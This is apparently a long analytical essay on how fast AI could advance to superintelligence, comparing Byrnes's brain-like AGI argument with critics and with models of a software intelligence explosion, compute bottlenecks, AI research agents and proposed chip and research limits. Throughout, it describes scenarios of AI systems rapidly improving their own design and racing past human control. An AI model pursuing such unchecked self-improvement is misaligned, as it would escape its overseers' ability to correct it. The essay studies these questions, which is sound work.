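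This counts against the idea of AGI on a 1996 desktop much more than against Byrnes's view. Byrnes, too, doubts that software can beat the brain's methods by several orders of magnitude, and he assumes only that a program can roughly match them. He and Cannell differ mainly over how well today's chips can run such a program. Cannell's argument about evolution is also weaker than it sounds, because people could have copied the brain's general approach without finding everything that makes it learn so quickly from so little data.

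### A simple core that nobody has found

Byrnes expects AGI to need so little computing power because he thinks current AI lacks a fairly simple method that the brain has. His evidence is the cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He believes the cortex starts out more or less random and gains nearly all its knowledge through learning. Its design has to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after the human line split from the chimpanzees'. Yet the same design enabled humans to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the layers work, but none has led to a program that can do what the cortex does. Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

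Byrnes explains how different he expects it to be by comparing three views of how an AI might learn a job such as industrial design. Economists tend to assume that people will have to adapt the AI to the job. Many AI researchers think other AIs will adapt it. Byrnes thinks nobody will need to adapt it, because it will work out how to do the job itself, as people do when they take up industrial design with the brains they already have.

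The cortex proves that such a method is possible, but not that it is simple or very different from what people already use. One commenter quoted Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience, as saying that AI models have already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that several rival designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well as the transformer, which suggests that design matters less than scale. Another commenter replied that these designs might all share the same flaw. Both explanations fit the evidence, so the comparison doesn't show whether a better method exists.

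Byrnes's most unusual claim is his guess that only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the first version of the new kind of AI that does anything impressive from superintelligence. He puts the elapsed time at 0 to 2 years, and fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. At the low end, a single training run could pass both points in the same week. He reads *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 forecast based on language models, as requiring millions of person-years for the same progress. Progress is also fast in that forecast, but only because AIs do most of the research. In terms of Bostrom's formula, the speed in *AI 2027* comes from enormous optimisation power, whereas Byrnes expects low recalcitrance.

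Byrnes expects so short a gap because he thinks the new AI won't begin by imitating people. A language model becomes useful early because it absorbs human abilities from text, but he thinks this way of learning stops working near the limit of what people already know. Brain-like AGI would have to work things out for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a new sign language. It would be less useful than a language model until it had solved nearly all the hard problems. He argues that little would then stop it from going further, just as AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and little more to surpass everyone.

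Byrnes expects much of the further gain to come from larger, faster versions and from copies that share what they learn. Once people understood the brain in outline, they could also draw on about 100,000 neuroscience papers to help with the remaining problems. AIs might then improve their own design as well, but he thinks this would only shorten a rise already nearly over.

### Why has nobody found it?

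Companies and universities have spent billions of dollars on AI, so an idea this valuable should be hard to overlook. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions seldom appear many years after they first became possible, but he names a few that did, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions Pearl's work on causality, which cleared up decades of confusion with a fairly simple framework.

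Another of Byrnes's examples was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which was still unsolved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. He imagined someone objecting that it would surely have been solved if companies had spent billions on it, or that its proof must be extraordinarily complicated. He answered both objections with "Maybe! But not necessarily", since many proofs look elegant once somebody has found them.

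Seventeen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

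The proof's 17 million lines are a poor measure of how complicated the idea is. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge admitted making the proof long partly as a joke. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, the final argument takes up 6.6% of the code, and the rest builds the theory it relies on. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this version also passed all the checks. An ordinary computer can check it in an hour or two, whereas the first version took a powerful machine 21 hours.

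Even the short version might fill more than a thousand pages, and it assumes everything in Lean's library. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Alpöge describes bringing two ideas together and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). So the new part may be short, but it depended on much earlier work, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content at least as well as it fits Byrnes's simple core. Mathematicians will know more when somebody can explain the proof, but Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still leaves thirteen steps unproved.

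The proof supports Byrnes's narrower point, since a result that many brilliant people wanted stayed hidden for 167 years and then appeared with little warning. Yudkowsky says that only a week earlier, forecasters were expecting a proof in 2035. But one result in mathematics can't show that a comparable discovery about intelligence is waiting to be made.

It also counts against Byrnes's expectation in 2025 that language models would remain research aids, in the same category as search engines and programming tools. He wrote that they would not reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", so he wasn't worried by the objection that they would reach it before any new method could. He also didn't expect them to discover the new method. A model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis does more than a search engine, because it goes beyond repeating what people know. Alpöge did guide the model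 for months, and mathematics is a favourable case because Lean can check the proof. But new learning methods can also be checked, at least where a small experiment shows whether one learns faster than another.

Byrnes's second reply, which the proof doesn't affect, was that the sudden rise he fears could still follow if language models do find the new method. This is true, but the discovery would then come from companies with huge data centres and very capable AI already in use, so the person in the basement would probably not be first.

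### What would slow it down?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply to Byrnes's post. He expected a weaker version of any new method to come first, as Christiano had argued about AI in general. This version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts. A company with a large data centre could still use it, and he expected it to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

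Byrnes thinks supporters of a gradual rise have to name an obstacle that would keep the new method below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, even though it could already do impressive things. Greenblatt named inefficiency, arguing that making a wasteful method as efficient as the brain takes time, and that until then progress depends on how quickly developers can get more chips. This is a good answer. A version that needed a thousand times Byrnes's own training figure would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about what OpenAI used for GPT-4, so large companies have been able to afford one since 2022.

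However, they would have to know about it. Byrnes had already argued in 2023 that most experiments take place on small computers. A university group or start-up that found a promising method might improve it on the machines it had, without first scaling it to thousands of chips and finding someone to pay for them. This work could go unnoticed if the method became impressive within months, but other people would probably notice if it took several years.

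Greenblatt also doubted that a simple core leads to quick results. He thought 30 pages could explain the core of modern language models, yet developers needed many years to get from the first ones to those of 2025. He also questioned the example of AlphaZero. From data on its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, he estimated that going from the level of a skilled human player to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. On Byrnes's figures, a three-week run on ten chips would become a three-week run on 300 to 3,000 chips. A large company could do this immediately, but a team in a basement would need a lot of money or a better method.

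They also disagreed about whether developers could combine the new method with imitation, which would make it useful earlier and the rise more gradual. Byrnes gave the example of a woman who automatically repeats whatever she hears others say in the same situation. He thought she would learn less because she would no longer stop to ask what a puzzling remark meant. Greenblatt replied that language models don't just repeat things, and that training them on miscellaneous computer code makes them better at many other tasks. He expected a brain-like system to benefit from the same data.

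Another commenter argued that natural selection keeps a change only if it helps straight away, so the brain's method must consist of parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are 20 such parts, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre AGI, and then spend years finding the rest. Someone else replied that engineers needn't find the parts in the order evolution did. The steam engine developed through many working stages, but a person copying a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

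Byrnes replied that he was measuring from a late starting point. Language models can already do so much that a new method will attract little attention until it can do something they can't, and by then most of its parts will be in place. This makes a short gap more believable, and the gap should get shorter as language models improve. But it also changes what the claim means, because the better language models are when the new method overtakes them, the less the world will resemble the unprepared one in the basement story, and the smaller the remaining step to superintelligence will be.

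### A new idea would find the computers already built

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks a new idea could matter soon even if it isn't cheap to run. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he addressed people who believe AGI must be far away because it requires a breakthrough beyond language models. He estimated the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it already has.

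His figures follow from a simple assumption. Suppose the last breakthrough of a given size was T years ago, the next is t years away, and today is equally likely to fall anywhere between them. The chance that the next one arrives within t years is then

t / (T + t)

This equals one half when t = T, and one quarter when t = T/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so there is a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance of that size within a little over five years.

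The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance comparable to the transformer, and more than 48 years for one comparable to deep learning. It uses a single date and ignores everything else people know about the subject, and someone has to choose which advances count. Alexander uses it to show that needing a new idea is no reason to feel safe for decades. It is good enough for that, but it doesn't show that the next big idea will lead to AGI. One commenter on Byrnes's post put the chance of AGI within ten years at only about 20% if progress with language models stalled.

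Alexander expects a new idea to spread faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and he thinks companies spent most of that time building up to larger models. Now that the data centres exist, a leading laboratory could quickly use a new method to train a model the size of a human brain. This is a hardware overhang of the kind Shulman and Sandberg analysed, but a few large companies own the hardware. It therefore supports the view that AI could advance quickly after a discovery, but not the claim that AGI needs little hardware.

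Alexander doesn't predict a sudden jump. He thinks laboratories will turn to new ideas only when language models stop improving, and that progress will then continue at about the same rate. That would be true if the new idea only kept scaling going, but one that made existing chips a thousand times as productive, as Byrnes expects, would push progress above the trend.

Several well-known researchers are looking for alternatives. According to Alexander, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning but not language models, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, left in late 2025 to start a company based on "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. V-JEPA 2, a world model his group built at Meta, learned from more than a million hours of video. After training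 on another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in a new setting.

Sutskever, one of the three people behind AlexNet, left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion by the following spring. In a November 2025 interview, he said that AI was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, and pointed out that no experiment in the original transformer paper had used more than 64 chips. His company had released no product by then. Other researchers work on a much smaller scale. In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters but solved 45% of a set of coloured-grid puzzles that many large language models had failed to solve. It can only do the kinds of puzzle it was trained on.

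These projects show that interesting ideas can still come from small experiments. None has shown broad ability on little hardware. A million hours of video is over a hundred years of continuous watching, far more than any child needs. The larger companies' funding also suggests that their founders don't expect one gaming card to be enough, though that funding pays for researchers as well as chips.

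### Limits on chips and limits on research

Governments can find a data centre with 100,000 chips fairly easily, because it needs a lot of electricity and very few companies make the chips. But they can't watch every gaming computer. About 130,000 RTX 4090s had been sold by January 2023, mostly to individuals. Byrnes expects that if training a superintelligence takes ten data-centre chips, tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it once the method is known. Monitoring big data centres would then help governments only a little.

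Large companies would still have more powerful AIs than anybody in a basement, but Byrnes doubts that they would use them to protect everyone else. He compares this with dangerous virus research, which governments have failed to ban despite having far more power than any laboratory. He also thinks it would not be enough for training to remain expensive, because he expects somebody to leak or steal the finished model eventually. If inference fits on a gaming card, anyone with a copy could run it.

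In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, suggest that it should be illegal to keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also want to make it illegal to publish research on more efficient and powerful AI methods. If Byrnes is right, eight such chips could train an AGI in about a month, so the chip limit would fail without the ban on research. By Cannell's estimates, the same chips would need between four and 400 years, so the limit might work for a long time, until better methods reduced the computation required.

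The book's argument no longer relies on the basement story. It warns against superintelligence built with anything like current methods, and the AI in its main scenario starts out on 200,000 chips in a company's data centre. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's reaction to the proof. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the obvious warning sign that people had named in advance, and said that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compared the result to a company that has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that may soon get there. He still fears a sudden rise, but now from large language models. The proposed ban on research remains as protection against a method that needs less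 computing power.

Byrnes would like AGI to come later, but he considers a ban on the relevant research so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing. This research consists of people testing small models and posting the results online. He notes that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, which spread anyway before courts struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers he considers most dangerous, who can present their alternatives as safer or easier to control. He can imagine a deliberate delay only if a group that was far ahead kept its method secret and used its lead for testing. He thinks this might delay AGI by some months, but not years.

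## Whether AI can improve itself quickly on a fixed stock of chips, 2023 to 2026

The abrupt rise that Yudkowsky described in 2008 could also start in a large company's data centre. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI systems will probably do most of the research and development (R&D) on new AI systems within a few years. They think this could compress years of progress into months or less. The group includes Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the first to see whether such a speed-up happens.

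A company can start using better software almost immediately, but new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Researchers therefore ask whether progress would keep accelerating if AI did all the research while the stock of chips stayed the same. That acceleration would be a software intelligence explosion. "Software" here means everything except the hardware, including training data, learning methods and the tools that let a model act on a computer.

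This version keeps the basement story's claim of an abrupt rise, but instead of claiming that AGI needs little hardware, it assumes only that the chips companies already own are enough. It also doesn't need the missing insights to be few, since thousands of small improvements could speed up research just as well as ten large ones. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson stress in their 2025 report for the research group Forethought that they assume business-as-usual improvements and no discontinuous jump in ability.

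The rise might or might not be local, depending on how quickly followers catch up. Suppose progress became ten times faster but followers still needed about four months to catch up, as open models recently have. The leader would then be ahead by more than three years of progress at today's pace. If followers also caught up ten times faster, the lead would still be about four months of progress at today's pace.

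### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson had published an earlier version through Open Philanthropy in 2023. He assumed that AGI could have been trained with 2020 methods given enough compute, possibly vastly more than anyone had used. In his model, better software only reduces the compute required, so the model excludes the possibility that AGI depends on a missing idea without which more compute is useless.

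Davidson multiplied software quality by physical compute to get "effective compute". If the software of 2025 gets as much out of one FLOP as the software of 2020 got out of ten, each FLOP in 2025 counts as ten in 2020. He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive work would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do a fifth of it, measured by economic value, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He then estimated how long it would take to get from the weaker AI to the stronger one.

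| Version of the estimate | Years |
|---|---|
| Human researchers only, simple calculation | 8 |
| Human researchers only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI helping with research and the economy | 5 |
| Median when the assumptions vary | 3 |

The change took less than ten months in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12 years in another tenth.

Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI. He reasoned that AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. At ten times that pace, efficiency would double ten times in a year, a thousandfold gain. But each doubling may take more research than the last, so the forecast depends on whether the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate.

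### When each doubling comes faster

Growth economists have a standard equation for this problem. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little compute it needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and let R be research effort. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^a

The exponent a measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If a = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, but a is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as software gets better.

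While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software also means more researchers. If software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, R is proportional to A, and in suitable units

dA/dt = A^(1 + a − b)

This has the same form as the growth equations of the 2008 debate. Progress accelerates if a is greater than b, usually written as r = a/b > 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before.

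| a | b | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 6.4 months |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 | 31 months |

In the second case progress continues, but its percentage rate keeps falling. In the first case progress eventually accelerates without limit, but it becomes ten times as fast only after 33 doublings, which would take more than 13 years if the first doubling took 12 months.

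Researchers can estimate r from past data. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady percentage rates, r equals the first rate divided by the second. For example, if efficiency doubled every 12 months while the number of researchers doubled every 18 months, r would be 1.5.

Eth and Davidson made this comparison for several areas of machine learning and computer science, using the number of human researchers in each field to measure effort. In image recognition, for instance, the compute needed to run a program at a fixed level of accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1. If so, the first AI able to automate all AI research might produce far more advanced systems within months.

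Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, rely on other 2025 estimates by Anson Ho and the economist Parker Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI research ran from 1.2 to 1.9. Their 90% ranges were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so the data for two of the three areas are compatible with an r below 1, which would mean that progress slows down.

Averaging the central estimates gives a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. With these figures, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

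These dates depend on a as well as r. An a of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if they sometimes duplicate one another's work. With the same r but a = 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. With the values in the first row of the table, a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, it takes five years.

The value of r is uncertain for other reasons too. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period the data cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training, which would make them too low. They also measure training efficiency, although the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency.

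### Whether more researchers help without more chips

The number of AIs doing research could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in the equivalent of a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the result is off by up to a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. This is a hardware overhang of the kind Shulman and Sandberg described, provided that an expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

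All those researchers would have to share the chips available for experiments. If testing each idea requires a large training run, most of the 20 million would be waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) express this objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. In the illustration below, labour and compute start out equally important, then the number of researchers grows while compute stays fixed.

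| σ | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | With a million times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers cannot raise research effort above a certain ceiling. An explosion would then require improvements to become easier to find as software gets better, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, the condition is again that r exceeds 1. When σ is exactly 1, the requirement is stricter, and in this example r would have to exceed 2.

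Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They measured how far the companies shifted from researchers to compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which is high enough to allow an intelligence explosion.

They then counted near-frontier experiments instead, defined as research compute divided by the compute in the company's leading training runs, because an experiment big enough to guide the design of GPT-2 may be of little use for GPT-4. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

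The two results differ because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose even faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If they were buying FLOP, they were replacing expensive labour with cheaper compute, so compute and labour are substitutes. If they were buying near-frontier experiments, they kept paying the rising price, apparently because they couldn't do without them.

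Neither number is very reliable. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024, that research compute was always a third of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of R&D compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in this ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

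Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps if researchers can keep learning from experiments at a fixed level of performance, but not if they have to test ideas at the frontier, because the same algorithms improve the leading training run in the same proportion, as Whitfill and Wu point out.

Better judgement is a more promising way around the problem. If AI researchers learned to use experiments a thousandth the size of the leading training run to predict what now takes experiments a hundredth its size, they could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs in some cases, and Chan and colleagues regard the evidence on compute as mixed.

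Training time is another possible limit. In their 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but a leading training run can take three months or more. Companies would have to improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, or make training much faster. Chan and colleagues mention both options and say it is unclear how far either can go.

A fixed stock of chips would also hold back improvements like the transformer, whose advantage grew as training runs became larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this counts against an explosion, but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Compute grows relatively little in that time, so little of the measured gain would come from larger scale. If his guess is right, this is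 a reasonable defence of estimates made inside companies. It is a weaker defence of the published values of r, which come from years when compute grew rapidly.

### What AI research agents have done

An AI that chose its experiments well would need fewer chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability in 20 language models and 24 human experts, using eight AI research problems such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. At least two experts worked on each problem, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted results. The same AI agent wrote and ran all the code, so programming skill made no difference.

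The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert on each problem, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. The leading models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before. As a rough exercise, Jaffe and Sherburn put the new rate into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

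Final scores improved much more slowly. Relative to the experts' scores, they doubled about every 15 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The newest models reach a good result much sooner than older ones, but their results after the full 40 hours haven't improved as much. One would expect this if improvements get harder to find.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality. Most adjusted known recipes or combined published methods. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did the human submissions, so 40 hours on a single chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

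The results probably overstate the models' ability, since every problem came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tried became about half as efficient, although the sample was too small for this to be statistically significant. The study also doesn't show whether AI can predict from small experiments what will work in the largest training runs, which is the skill that would help most with a shortage of chips.

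AI systems have done worse on whole research projects. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reports a test by Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton. The team gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two new machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The papers' authors graded the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The system ran hundreds of experiments and produced a competent literature review, but it settled on hypotheses too early and didn't go back when a method failed. It also left much of its time and computing unused, so more chips would not have helped.

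Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. At best, the agents achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

AI models are also weak at choosing what to work on. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what people published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions of that work but were much worse at predicting its concrete approaches. This comparison measures resemblance to human research, so an idea better than anything people thought of would score badly. Anthropic instead asked models to choose between pairs of safety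 research proposals that experienced researchers had already compared. Other researchers would agree with the experienced researchers' choices only an estimated 77% of the time, so even experienced people often differ over which ideas are worth trying.

### Speed-ups inside the companies

Company figures show AI taking over much of the daily work. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of R&D work that AI completed there with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

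These figures don't show how much faster research goes. If a quarter of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only a third faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as tasks that complement one another, so the tasks only people can do increasingly hold back the rest. In this model, better AI gets more research out of each chip and reduces the share of work that needs people.

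Most direct estimates of the speed-up come from asking the people involved. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about four times. Such answers can be badly wrong. A 2025 METR experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the fourfold figure to check whether progress is already feeding on itself. The calculation measures ability in points on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests. For acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI was giving programmers little measurable help. A fourfold gain over 16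 points works out to

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% a point. At 15% a point, Anthropic's researchers would have had to become about nine times as productive.

The true return is probably below 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because coding is only part of research. The 15% threshold is also rough, because it is based on the assumption that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent points have probably been worth more than earlier ones. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are likely approaching the threshold.

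### Whether AI has found a big idea about AI

None of these studies reports that an idea found by AI caused an abrupt jump in AI ability. According to Whitfill and Wu, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that invents and tests algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. That saving is useful on a large training run, but it is the kind of small gain Hanson expected progress to consist of.

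A company might keep a more valuable discovery to itself, at least until rivals noticed how good its models had become. But a software explosion doesn't require such a discovery, because r measures the return on all improvements together, including small ones. Some small gains run out, however, such as those from fitting programs to particular chips. AI is likely to help most with this kind of engineering, because it is much easier to check whether a program runs faster than whether a new model design is better.

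*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore predicts "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process it is good at until the other parts limit further progress. It also considers the possibility that an AI working on narrow benchmarks finds a method that learns from few examples and keeps learning while in use. This method would closely resemble the one Byrnes thinks is missing, and could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.
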